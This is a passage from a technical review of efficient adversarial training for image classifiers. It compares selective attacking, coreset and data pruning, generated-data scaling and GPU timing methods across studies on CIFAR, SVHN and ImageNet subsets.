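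On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, attacking only the 25% of each batch chosen by margin selection gave 40.25% robust accuracy under a PGD-40 test, compared with 38.02% for full PGD training, which attacks every image. Gradient matching reached 32.19%, and attacking a random quarter of each batch reached 30.23%. Margin selection also had the highest clean accuracy of the four, at 79.32%. Its 10-point lead over random selection in robust accuracy contradicts Losch and colleagues, who found that random subsets did about as well as difficult ones.

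### Choosing by sensitivity to augmentation

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, argue that margin, loss and entropy share a weakness, because they depend only on the network's output at the original image. An image can have a large margin while the output changes sharply a short distance away. Their method, AGAT, therefore also looks at the output on an altered copy of each image. The copy $\tilde x$ comes from random augmentations such as flipping, shifting, reshaping or erasing part of the picture, which leave its correct label unchanged. The score is

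$$\text{ALS}(x) = \frac{\|f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(\tilde x)\|_2}{\|x-\tilde x\|_2 + \eta}$$

where *f* is the vector of class scores and η is a small constant. If the augmentation moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 12 and the class scores move by 3, ALS is 0.25. The median on CIFAR-10 was 0.22 at epoch 12, and one image in a hundred scored above 0.66.

AGAT computes this score for every image in the batch, attacks the images with the highest scores, and trains on the rest unperturbed. Its selection is deterministic, unlike margin selection, so with a share of 20% and a batch of 128 it always attacks the top 26 images. Scoring takes two forward runs, or about two-thirds of a pass, so an update with a ten-step attack at this share takes roughly 3.7 passes.

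Asante and colleagues compared AGAT with random selection, margin selection and full PGD training. They tested with PGD-50 and averaged each result over three runs. The table below lists their robust accuracies alongside those of Ye and colleagues.

| Study and dataset | Share attacked | Random | Margin | Study's other rule | Every image attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, MNIST | 25% | 88.98% | 91.25% | 90.77% (gradient matching) | 91.14% |
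| Ye and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 25% | 30.23% | 40.25% | 32.19% (gradient matching) | 38.02% |
| Asante and colleagues, MNIST | 20% | 91.82% | 91.60% | 93.52% (AGAT) | 93.86% |
| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 31.95% | 31.92% | 38.49% (AGAT) | 36.09% |
| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 31.00% | 31.46% | 37.85% (AGAT) | 36.09% |
| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 20% | 10.22% | 12.83% | 18.27% (AGAT) | 14.21% |
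| Asante and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 20% | 8.79% | 5.85% | 12.90% (AGAT) | 8.81% |

AGAT was the most robust method on every dataset except MNIST, where it came within half a point of full PGD training. The low accuracies in the last column suggest that part of its lead over full training may be due to a weak baseline. Its lead over attacking the same share of images chosen at random is more relevant to the question of which images to attack, and that lead was a large 6.5 points on CIFAR-10.

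The clean accuracy results cast some doubt on selection as the explanation. On Tiny ImageNet, with 30% of each batch attacked, AGAT had 40.66% clean accuracy and random selection had 30.82%. Both methods train on the other 70% without an attack, so a 10-point difference from the choice of images alone would be surprising. Another part of the training procedure may have differed between them. A version of AGAT that computes the scores but selects images at random, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the gain comes from the scores.

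Oddly, the random baseline was also more robust with 20% of the images attacked than with 30% on all three colour-image datasets. In Losch and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, robust accuracy generally rose with the share of attacked images.

Loss-based selection did badly in the same comparison. At a 20% share on CIFAR-10, it reached 29.52% robust accuracy and only 44.66% clean accuracy. But Mendonça and colleagues recommend keeping half of the pool on CIFAR-10, so the comparison didn't test their method at its intended setting.

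### Why do the two studies disagree about margins?

On CIFAR-10, margin selection beat random selection by 10 points in Ye and colleagues' experiment, but the two were level when Asante and colleagues repeated the comparison. Random selection scored between 30% and 32% in both studies. The results differ mostly because margin selection fell from 40.25% to 31.92%.

The difference in the attacked share can't explain this, because margin and random selection also gave nearly equal results when 30% of examples were attacked. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Ye and colleagues report only one run for each method, but in the repeat the results for margin selection had a standard deviation of less than one point.

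The test attack is a more plausible cause. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, an ordinarily trained network kept 11.55% accuracy under PGD-40 on CIFAR-10. Such a network normally drops to zero at this budget, as it did under Asante and colleagues' PGD-50 test. The PGD-40 attack may therefore have been weaker than its number of steps suggests. A weak attack would overstate every method's robustness to some extent, and margin selection's the most if training on images near the boundary made the gradients less useful to an attacker. AutoAttack could reveal this. Ye and colleagues list it in their set-up but report only PGD results.

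The random baseline in the original experiment may also have been at a disadvantage. Its clean accuracy was 71.28%, more than 7 points below that of full PGD training. Attacking fewer images should raise clean accuracy, as it did for Losch and colleagues, or at least not lower it. The random run may have scored lower because it trained only on the attacked quarter of each batch and left out the clean loss on the whole batch. Margin selection would then have trained on four times as many images per update, and the comparison would be weak evidence about which images to attack.

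Differences in the loss could also have affected the repeat. With λ = 1, Ye and colleagues' loss gives the attacked images half of the total weight, however few there are. AGAT's loss averages one term per image, so with λ = 1 and 20% of the images attacked, those images get only a fifth of the weight. If Asante and colleagues trained their margin baseline with AGAT's loss, they considerably reduced the influence of its attacks. Losch and colleagues' transfer experiments show how much this weighting can matter. Neither study reports the value of λ it used.

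Training length is another possible explanation. The ordinarily trained network reached 83.46% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the repeat, compared with 89.27% in the original, so the repeat probably used shorter runs. Margins may be a poor guide early in training, and a short run leaves less time for them to become useful.

Losch and colleagues' results suggest that selecting examples by scores of this kind works little better than selecting them at random. They trained for 200 epochs, tested with AutoAttack, and compared each ranking with several random subsets. But they fixed their rankings before adversarial training began, using a network that wasn't robust, whereas margin selection updates its scores with every batch. An up-to-date margin could be more informative. Testing this would require training with margin selection and with random selection, using the same loss and number of epochs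 over several seeds, and evaluating the resulting models with AutoAttack.

### Do scores at a single point miss fragile images?

Asante and colleagues support AGAT with two theorems about the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the network's output per unit of change in the input within some distance of an image. A large value means the output changes steeply somewhere near the image.

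Their first theorem states that a large margin and a small loss at an image don't limit this constant. The proof constructs a classifier with two class scores:

$$f_1(z) = A - n\langle z - x_0, u\rangle, \qquad f_2(z) = 0$$

Here *x₀* is the image, *u* is a direction of length 1, and *A* and *n* are positive numbers. At *x₀* the margin is *A*, and the output changes at a rate of *n* per unit along *u*. *A* and *n* can be chosen separately, so however large the margin is, the slope can be larger.

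The theorem is correct, but ALS measures only the slope, and an image's vulnerability depends on both the slope and the margin. The decision boundary in this example lies at a distance of *A*/*n* from the image. With *A* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, the distance is 0.01, so a small perturbation changes the answer. With *A* = 1,000 and *n* = 100, the distance is 10, so no smaller perturbation changes the answer, even though the slope is steep.

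The classifier in the proof is also linear, which makes it a poor illustration of the problem. Its slope is the same everywhere, so ranking images by the size of their margin ranks them exactly by their distance from the boundary. ALS does much worse on it. If an augmentation moves the image by *d*, and η is negligible, the score is

$$\frac{n\,|\langle d, u\rangle|}{\|d\|} = n\,|\cos(d, u)|$$

This depends on the direction the augmentation happens to move the image, not on how close the image is to the boundary. A deep network's slope does vary between images, so ALS could be informative for such a network, but the theorem doesn't establish how often an image with a large margin is fragile.

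The second theorem states that ALS can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant, provided that the augmented image lies within the neighbourhood over which the constant is defined. This is because the constant is the largest rate of change over all pairs of points in the neighbourhood, and ALS is the rate for one of those pairs. A high score therefore means that the output changes at least that steeply somewhere nearby. A low score doesn't rule out a much steeper change in another direction, because AGAT tries one direction at random rather than searching for the worst one, as an attacker does.

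The neighbourhood also has to be much larger than the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image can move a Euclidean distance of at most 1.7, even if all 3,072 of its values change by the maximum amount. An augmentation that changed half of the values by 0.2 each would move it by 7.8. Flipping or erasing part of an image can change single pixels by far more than 8/255. The theorem therefore links ALS to the network's behaviour over a region containing many images the attacker cannot produce, and steep changes there needn't mean the network is fragile within the budget.

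Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ALS finds fragile images. Asante and colleagues showed that ALS scores vary widely between images and that the top 30% include all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The mix of classes could itself help if, as Losch and colleagues suspect, diversity matters more than difficulty. A more direct test would take images with similar margins and check whether PGD succeeds more often on those with high ALS scores.

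## Can part of the training set be left out?

Pruning removes images from the training set, which saves both the attacks and the update passes on those images, while selective methods keep every image and save compute only on the attacks. Training on half of CIFAR-10 takes about half as long, but it usually lowers clean accuracy by a few points, and often robust accuracy by a few points too. The most robust CIFAR-10 models have instead been trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

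### Removing images or leaving them unattacked

Suppose training attacks a share *f* of the images with K steps each. For each batch of the original dataset, this takes *f*(K + 1) passes if the other images are removed, and 1 + *f*K if they are kept but not attacked. With half the images attacked and ten attack steps, removing the rest reduces the number of passes only from 6 to 5.5. In one-step training, it reduces the number by a third, from 1.5 to 1.

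Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, measured the effect of keeping unattacked images in the training set. They trained a ResNet-18 on a selected half of CIFAR-10, with and without the other half as clean images. Without the clean images, the network had 80.67% clean accuracy and 45.23% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD test. Adding them raised clean accuracy to 84.31% and lowered robust accuracy to 40.05%, and training time rose only from 148 to 153 minutes. The choice between removing images and leaving them unattacked therefore mostly affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

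### A subset that stands in for the whole

A coreset is a small weighted subset chosen to behave like the full dataset. For training, the relevant behaviour is the gradient, since that is all the weight update uses. If φ*ᵢ* is the worst-case loss on image *i*, adversarial coreset selection looks for a subset *C* and weights γ that solve

$$\min_{C,\,\gamma}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\phi_i(\theta)\;-\;\sum_{j\in C}\gamma_j\,\nabla\phi_j(\theta)\Big\|$$

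For example, suppose a network has two parameters and four images have gradients (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), which add up to (4, 2). Keeping the first and third images with a weight of 2 each gives the same total. No weighting of the first two images can match it, because both gradients are zero in the second component. The objective depends on the subset as a whole, whereas margin or loss selection scores each image separately and could choose several near-duplicates.

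Dolatabadi and colleagues motivate this objective with a convergence bound. After *T* updates, the best total loss reached so far exceeds the minimum by at most

$$\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\Delta}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Gamma_t$$

Here Γ*ₜ* is the mismatch between the two gradients at update *t*, Δ bounds how far the weights are from the best ones, and σ bounds how steep the loss is. Longer training shrinks the first term, but the second averages the mismatch over all updates, so it stays large if the subset is a poor match. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, so it gives a reason to try the method on deep networks but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

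Finding the best subset exactly is NP-hard, so the method uses approximate solvers developed for ordinary training. One solver, CRAIG, picks images so that every image in the dataset has a selected one with a similar gradient. It weights each selected image by the number of images it represents. Another, GradMatch, adds one image at a time, choosing the one whose gradient best matches the part of the full dataset's gradient that the selected images don't yet account for. It recalculates all the weights after each addition.

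Those solvers were designed for clean images. For adversarial training, the gradients have to come from attacked ones, which makes selection expensive:

1. Train on the full dataset for a warm-up period.
2. Attack every training image and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the last layer only.
3. Group the images into batches, and use CRAIG or GradMatch to choose batches and their weights.
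4. Run adversarial training on the weighted subset, usually for 10 to 20 epochs, then return to the second stage.

Last-layer gradients take about as much compute as a forward run. With a ten-step attack, selecting a subset once therefore takes about 10.3 passes per batch, nearly as many as a full epoch of PGD training. Selecting every 20 epochs adds about 5% of the compute for full training, and every 10 epochs adds about 9%. For some runs, Dolatabadi and colleagues selected with a one-step attack instead, which makes the overhead almost negligible.

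### Results for different kinds of attack

Coreset selection leaves the attack unchanged, so it works with any perturbation limit, whereas most one-step methods rely on FGSM, which is designed for the ℓ∞ norm. The table compares full training with GradMatch selection. Perceptual training measures perturbation size with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

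| Training attack, dataset and network | Share kept | Clean accuracy, full → subset | Robust accuracy, full → subset | Time relative to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50% | 83.1% → 80.7% | 41.4% → 45.2% | 51% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 50% | 86.3% → 83.5% | 45.5% → 42.2% | 50% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50% | 85.4% → 83.1% | 44.2% → 41.5% | 52% |
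| ℓ2 PGD, SVHN, ResNet-18 | 30% | 95.3% → 95.6% | 53.0% → 50.4% | 32% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, ImageNet-100, ResNet-34 | 50% | 67.1% → 65.2% | 40.5% → 40.7% | 47% |
| Perceptual, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 40% | 86.0% → 83.1% | 48.0% → 46.1% | 47% |

The tests used PGD attacks in the same norm as training, except in the last row, which averages four attacks that the network did not train against. That average hides larger losses, such as a drop in robust accuracy of almost 4 points, from 37.96% to 34.11%, under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack. The other rows have no AutoAttack results, so their losses may be understated too.

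The gain in the first row probably comes from robust overfitting in the full run, judging by experiments in which Dolatabadi and colleagues also halved the number of epochs. These are their results for the Wide ResNet with ℓ∞ PGD training.

| Training data | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50 test) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 120 | 86.25% | 45.49% | 2,713 |
| Selected half | 120 | 83.47% | 42.16% | 1,364 |
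| All images | 60 | 86.79% | 48.86% | 1,024 |
| Selected half | 60 | 84.28% | 48.98% | 523 |

Halving the epochs was clearly better than halving the data. It raised robust accuracy by more than 3 points, while coreset selection lowered it by about as much. Some of the difference in time arose because epochs ran faster in the shorter runs, but even at the slower speed, 60 epochs on the full data would have taken no longer than 120 epochs on half the data.

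Doing both halved the time again, with no loss of robust accuracy and a 2.5-point drop in clean accuracy. The experiments did not include the natural comparison, a 30-epoch run on all the images.

### Random pruning is hard to beat

Kaufmann and colleagues tested a simpler approach on one-step training. They permanently removed part of the dataset at epoch 3. One version removed images at random, and another removed equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over 30 models.

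| Images removed | Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.68% | 44.59% | 30.2 |
| 20% | Random | 73.26% | 39.63% | 25.6 |
| 20% | Highest and lowest loss | 70.71% | 37.84% | 26.4 |
| 60% | Random | 64.04% | 33.54% | 16.0 |
| 60% | Highest and lowest loss | 50.64% | 25.32% | 16.6 |

Random removal was better than the loss-based rule on every measure, including time, since it doesn't compute or sort the losses. But removing a fifth of the images saved 15% of the time and lowered robust accuracy by 5 points, too large a loss for the time saved. On MNIST, the loss-based rule did better than random removal. With 60% of the images removed, its robust accuracy was 0.06 points higher than that of full training, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

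In *Less is More*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) cite the random result as a reason to doubt loss-based pruning and propose two alternatives. One matches gradients, much like Dolatabadi and colleagues' method. The other, Adv-GLISTER, sets aside a tenth of the training images for validation and looks for the training subset that gives the lowest adversarial loss on those images. Both methods reselect the subset every 20 epochs.

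Li and colleagues' headline speed-ups, 3.44 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.02 times on CIFAR-100, both come from Adv-GLISTER with the MART loss. They are close to what one would expect from the reduction in data, since the CIFAR-10 runs kept 30% of the images and the CIFAR-100 runs kept 50%. Accuracy was lower than with full training in both cases, although the paper describes the accuracy of pruned training as similar or superior. Under AutoAttack it fell from 46.94% to 39.86% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.66% to 19.79% on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy fell by more than 8 points on both.

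They also combined pruning with BulletTrain, which gives fewer attack steps to images that need them less. The results with TRADES on a ResNet-18 were as follows.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, all images | 82.73% | 49.06% | 416 | 55.85% | 23.39% | 388 |
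| BulletTrain, all images | 84.60% | 47.93% | 193 | 59.43% | 23.85% | 174 |
| Adv-GLISTER | 77.62% | 41.61% | 121 | 51.26% | 20.57% | 203 |
| Adv-GLISTER with BulletTrain | 79.21% | 40.77% | 73 | 53.54% | 20.02% | 106 |

Combining pruning with BulletTrain was 5.7 times as fast as TRADES on CIFAR-10, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 8.3 points lower. BulletTrain alone lost only 1.1 points, so most of the loss came from pruning. On CIFAR-100, BulletTrain on the full dataset was faster than Adv-GLISTER and more accurate on both measures, so pruning made sense only if speed mattered more than accuracy.

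Part of the drop in accuracy could come from training for fewer updates, because a smaller dataset has fewer batches per epoch. But doubling the run to 200 epochs raised Adv-GLISTER's accuracy under AutoAttack only from 41.61% to 42.43%, so the missing images themselves seem to matter. Li and colleagues did not compare against a random subset, so it remains unclear whether their selection rules beat random selection, which loss-based pruning failed to do.

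### Keeping the easy images

EasyCore, from *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025), beats random selection in most of its tests by discarding the hard images. It trains an ordinary network once, averages the size of each image's pixel gradient over all epochs, and keeps the images with the smallest averages. Adversarial training then uses this same subset throughout.

The table shows results for TRADES with a ResNet-18 under a PGD-20 test at 8/255.

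| Dataset | Share kept | Random: clean | Random: robust | EasyCore: clean | EasyCore: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 66.94% | 36.27% | 68.05% | 38.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 78.07% | 46.27% | 79.45% | 48.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 34.72% | 14.05% | 39.12% | 19.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 47.54% | 22.40% | 50.25% | 25.53% |

EasyCore's advantage over random selection was largest on CIFAR-100. It did not always hold on ImageNet-100, where keeping 40% of the images gave 51.66% robust accuracy with EasyCore and 52.76% with random selection.

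Ramesh and colleagues also tested adversarial coreset selection, as described in *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021), the earlier version of Dolatabadi and colleagues' work. They used CRAIG as the solver and selected a new subset every 20 epochs. With 20% of the images kept, the method beat random selection on CIFAR-10 (40.26% against 36.27%) but did worse on CIFAR-100 (12.66% against 14.05%). The gap on CIFAR-100 grew to almost 5 points when both methods kept 60%. The comparison may be unfair to coreset selection, because Ramesh and colleagues switched off the warm-up on the full dataset that Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend.

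EasyCore's ranking also takes compute. The ordinary run takes one pass per batch in each epoch, and computing the pixel gradients afterwards takes another. If the ranking run is as long as the adversarial one, keeping 60% of the images takes 9.2 passes instead of 7.2, compared with 12 for full TRADES. But the ranking can be reused for other networks, so the extra compute matters less to someone who trains several models on the same data.

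Preferring to keep easy images seems to be the opposite of what Losch and colleagues found when they attacked only part of the training set, where the easiest images were the worst ones to attack. The difference may be that in their experiments the network could still learn what a class looked like from the images that weren't attacked. Removing an image loses that information, and typical examples of a class are probably the most harmful to lose. Kaufmann and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since removing only low-loss images did far more damage than removing only high-loss ones.

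### More data makes networks more robust

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled ones. They trained a classifier on the labelled images, used it to label the new ones, and ran adversarial training on everything. Robust accuracy was more than 5 points higher than the best previous results. On SVHN, where the correct labels for the extra images were available, using those labels instead of the classifier's added less than a point to the gain.

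Later work replaced the collected images with generated ones, from diffusion models and similar image generators. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the adversarial loss with a formula of the form

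$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of images. The constants *B* and *E* depend on image quality, measured by FID, a score for how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones. Lower is better. Poor images raise the loss that remains even with unlimited data, and they also change how to spend compute. With the worst generator, most extra compute should go into a larger network. With good ones, network and dataset should grow at about the same rate.

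The previous top model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point higher. Their best model, a Wide ResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy, a record when they published it in 2024. It was trained on 500 million samples, as many as in 10,000 epochs of CIFAR-10.

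More data alone won't solve the problem. The fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model. Human performance may be only about 90%, because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. The human estimate is based on three members of the research team and assumes that they would have correctly classified every image the model got right.

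### Can pruning and added data work together?

The pruning studies shrink the dataset but keep the number of epochs fixed, so the network trains on fewer images in total and repeats each one as often as before. In the scaling experiments, the network trained on almost every image only once. These results suggest that a fixed amount of compute is better used on new images than on repeats, so images can be discarded if there are others to replace them. One of Bartoldson and colleagues' models reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack without training on any original CIFAR-10 images, although the generator had been trained on them.

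Selection makes more sense when the pool of images is large. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) clusters extra images by their features inside a network and uses the clusters to choose which to keep. Keeping 20% of the external images gave 60.7% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 62.5% for all of them. That 20% is still 100,000 images from a pool of 500,000, twice the size of the original training set. Pruning the extra images therefore loses part of the gain from added data, while pruning CIFAR-10 itself shrinks a dataset that was already too small.

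The smaller pool also shortened training. Robust accuracy peaked after 100 epochs with the selected images, 200 with all the external images and 400 with a full set of generated images. If an epoch has the same number of batches in each case, training on the selected images takes half the compute of training on all the external images and a quarter of the compute of training on the generated set. The saving would be larger if epochs grew with the dataset.

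The compute used by the selection rule matters more as the pool grows. Suppose the rule keeps one image in five and TRADES trains once on each kept image, which takes 12 passes. Scoring all five with a forward run adds only about 1.7 passes. Attacking all five to compare their gradients, as adversarial coreset selection does, takes more than 50. That method saves compute only because it reuses its subset for many epochs, so it is poorly suited to training runs in which almost every image is new.

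## Do fewer attacks mean a shorter training run?

Attacking fewer images shortens training only if full training keeps the GPU busy enough. BulletTrain, which gives most images a short attack or none, cut the training time of a large network on one GPU by a factor of 2.2. With a small network on four GPUs, it took 173 minutes, compared with 162 for full PGD training. BulletTrain needs less than half the arithmetic of full training, so anyone counting passes would have expected a large saving in both cases.

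### Why passes and minutes diverge

A GPU runs a network as a long series of small programs, at least one for each layer. The computer has to launch each program, reserve memory for its results and wait for it to finish, which takes about as long for 30 images as for 128. A small batch already leaves many of the GPU's arithmetic units idle, so removing images from it idles more units without finishing the pass any sooner. The attack steps can't run in parallel, because each one starts from the result of the previous one.

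Scoring the images adds another run through the network, with its own fixed overhead. The code also has to sort the scores, copy the chosen images into a smaller batch and then put them back. A count of passes doesn't include this sorting and copying.

Training still needs the update pass however few images are attacked, and this pass often takes longer than an attack pass. An ordinary training step also includes loading and augmenting the images, which the attack steps don't repeat. In CIFAR-10 runs by Asante and colleagues, full PGD training took 5.8 times as long as ordinary training, although it made 11 times as many passes. Removing every attack could therefore have made training at most 5.8 times as fast.

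### Selective training on the clock

When margin selection attacks a quarter of each batch, it takes 3.75 passes per update instead of 11, so training should be 2.9 times as fast. Ye and colleagues timed full PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 255.62 minutes, so margin selection should have taken 87 minutes. It took 198.53 minutes, which is 22% less than full PGD training. They describe this 1.29-fold speedup as nearly twofold.

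Judging roughly from the training times, a pass on a quarter of the images took about 69% as long as a pass on all of them. Full training makes 11 passes on the whole batch, so each accounts for about 23 minutes of the run. Selective training makes one clean pass on the whole batch and 11 passes on a quarter of it, ten for the attack and one for the update. Subtracting 23 minutes for the clean pass from the total of 198.53 minutes leaves about 16 minutes for each smaller pass. Slow selection code could account for part of that time.

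Asante and colleagues timed several methods with an 18-layer ResNet on one L40S GPU. The table shows total training time in minutes. Loss-based selection, the method from Mendonça and colleagues, attacks every image before choosing among them.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.25 | 8.07 | 64.68 |
| Full PGD-10 | 18.73 | 36.63 | 230.21 |
| Loss-based selection, 20% | 24.18 | 23.97 | 247.51 |
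| Margin selection, 20% | 99.94 | 100.09 | 403.07 |
| AGAT, 20% | 16.13 | 15.95 | 114.03 |
| AGAT, 30% | 16.33 | 16.56 | 121.51 |

AGAT, which chooses images by how much augmentation changes the network's output, saved 14% of the training time on CIFAR-10 when it attacked 20% of the images. Its pass count predicts a saving of about two-thirds, but the measured times give a fairer estimate. Ordinary training took 3.25 minutes, so the attacks in full adversarial training took about 15.5. Attacking a fifth of the images should take 3.1 minutes and scoring should add at most about 2.2, for a total of 8.5 minutes. The run took nearly twice that long. Raising the share from 20% to 30% means 50% more attacks, but it lengthened the run by only 1%, so most of the attack time didn't depend on the number of images attacked.

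Margin selection took more than five times as long as full training on CIFAR-10. Fixed overhead can't explain this, because at worst it would make the smaller attack take as long as the full one. A margin is simple to compute once the network has produced its scores. Raising the share to 30% didn't lengthen the CIFAR-10 run (98.61 minutes), so something other than the attack took most of the time. The most likely cause is inefficient code, so the result is weak evidence of how fast margin selection could be.

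### Why did full training take twice as long on CIFAR-100?

The larger savings that Asante and colleagues report for AGAT, 56.5% on CIFAR-100 and 50.5% on Tiny ImageNet, depend on full PGD training being unusually slow on those datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, all the same size, and the network differs only in its last layer. But full PGD training took 1.96 times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training took 2.5 times as long. Each of the three selective methods took about the same time on both datasets.

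The paper doesn't explain this. Its appendix contains only the proofs of the two theorems, and the description of the experiments doesn't give the number of epochs. The dataset doesn't explain the slowdown either. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, full PGD training took 162 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 166 on CIFAR-100. In the AGAT study, ordinary and full training may have run for more epochs on CIFAR-100, or shared the GPU with other jobs. If full training had taken 18.73 minutes on CIFAR-100, as it did on CIFAR-10, AGAT would have saved 15%.

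Tiny ImageNet shows a similar pattern. It has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10, each with four times as many pixels, so training should take roughly eight times as long. AGAT took 7.1 times as long, full training 12.3 times and ordinary training 19.9 times. If full training had taken only eight times as long, it would have taken 150 minutes and AGAT would have saved 24%. AGAT could plausibly save somewhat more than on CIFAR-10, because bigger images keep the GPU busier. Raising AGAT's share from 20% to 30% lengthened the run by 7% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 1% on CIFAR-10.

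### Measuring a GPU's spare capacity

Zhan and colleagues introduced a way to tell in advance whether a smaller attack will save time. Overhead throughput is the number of batches a GPU can attack in one call before the running time starts to rise. Measuring it takes no training:

1. Fix the network, the GPU, the batch size and the number of attack steps.
2. Attack dummy images and record the time, starting with a fraction of a batch and increasing the number of images each time.
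3. Plot time against the number of images. The curve is nearly flat at first and then rises in proportion.
4. Read off the point where it starts to rise faster, and divide by the batch size.

The images can be dummies because the time depends on the network and the input size, not on the images' content. The last stage requires some judgement because the curve bends gradually.

Zhan and colleagues measured four set-ups with batches of 128 and a ten-step attack. The last column shows how long an attack on a quarter of the batch should take, relative to an attack on all of it. If *O* is the overhead throughput and ρ the share attacked, a perfectly flat curve followed by a proportional rise gives

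$$\frac{\max(\rho,\, O)}{\max(1,\, O)}$$

| Network | GPU | Overhead throughput | In images | Attack time at ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Four RTX 6000 Ada | 6 batches | 768 | 100% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | Four RTX 6000 Ada | 3 batches | 384 | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | One RTX 4090 | 1 batch | 128 | 100% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | One RTX 4090 | 0.125 batches | 16 | 25% |

Selecting which examples to attack saves attack time only in the last row. In the other three rows, a full batch fits within the fixed overhead, so a smaller batch takes just as long. Ye and colleagues' times would be consistent with about 0.7 of a batch fitting within the overhead, which is between the last two rows.

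### Attacking several batches in one call

If a GPU can attack six batches in the time it takes to attack one, the obvious remedy is to give it six. Jung and colleagues had already noticed the overhead when they developed DBAC, which attacks a random share of each batch, and they suggested attacking five batches at a time. Zhan and colleagues' method, Attack Rider, uses the overhead throughput to set the number. It works with any existing form of adversarial training:

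1. Choose a packing size *e*, the number of full batches' worth of images to attack in one call. It should be no larger than the overhead throughput.
2. Read *b* = *e*/ρ batches from the training set, rounding up.
3. Select the images to attack from all *b* batches, and attack them in a single call.
4. Shuffle the attacked and unattacked images together, and divide them into *b* batches of the original size.
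5. Update the weights *b* times, once on each batch.

Let σ be the time for one attack call divided by the time for one update. Without packing, *b* batches take *b* attacks and *b* updates. With packing, they take one attack and *b* updates, so the speed-up is

$$\frac{b\sigma + b}{\sigma + b}$$

Suppose BulletTrain attacks 40% of the images with ten steps each, and *e* is 2. Then *b* is 5, and the attacked images fill two batches. If an attack takes ten times as long as an update, five batches take 5 × 10 + 5 = 55 units of time without packing and 10 + 5 = 15 with it, so training is 3.67 times as fast. The speed-up can't exceed σ + 1, however many batches are packed, because every batch still needs its own update.

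The formula usually overestimates the speed-up. For PGD-10 with six batches it predicts a factor of 4.13, but training time fell from 162 minutes to 47, a factor of 3.42. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference to fixed overhead in both the attack and the update, which makes σ smaller than the number of steps. The measured speed-up implies that σ was about 5.6. On that estimate, attacks took 138 of the 162 minutes and updates took 24, and packing cut the attack time to 23 minutes. N-FGSM, the one-step method with extra noise, provides a rough check: training with one attack step per update should take about 38 minutes, and N-FGSM took 36.

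### Seven methods with and without packing

Zhan and colleagues applied Attack Rider to seven methods on CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 for 120 epochs on four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs. They recommend a packing size of 2 for BulletTrain and 6 for the rest. TDAT is another one-step method, with a weighted loss similar to that of TRADES. Each pair of figures gives the result without packing, then with it.

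| Training method | *e* | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 6 | 162 → 47 | 84.76% → 83.99% | 46.72% → 46.77% |
| BulletTrain, PGD loss | 2 | 173 → 58 | 86.56% → 86.48% | 45.58% → 45.01% |
| DBAC | 6 | 167 → 41 | 85.33% → 85.36% | 46.32% → 46.15% |
| TRADES | 6 | 185 → 65 | 81.14% → 82.59% | 48.72% → 48.82% |
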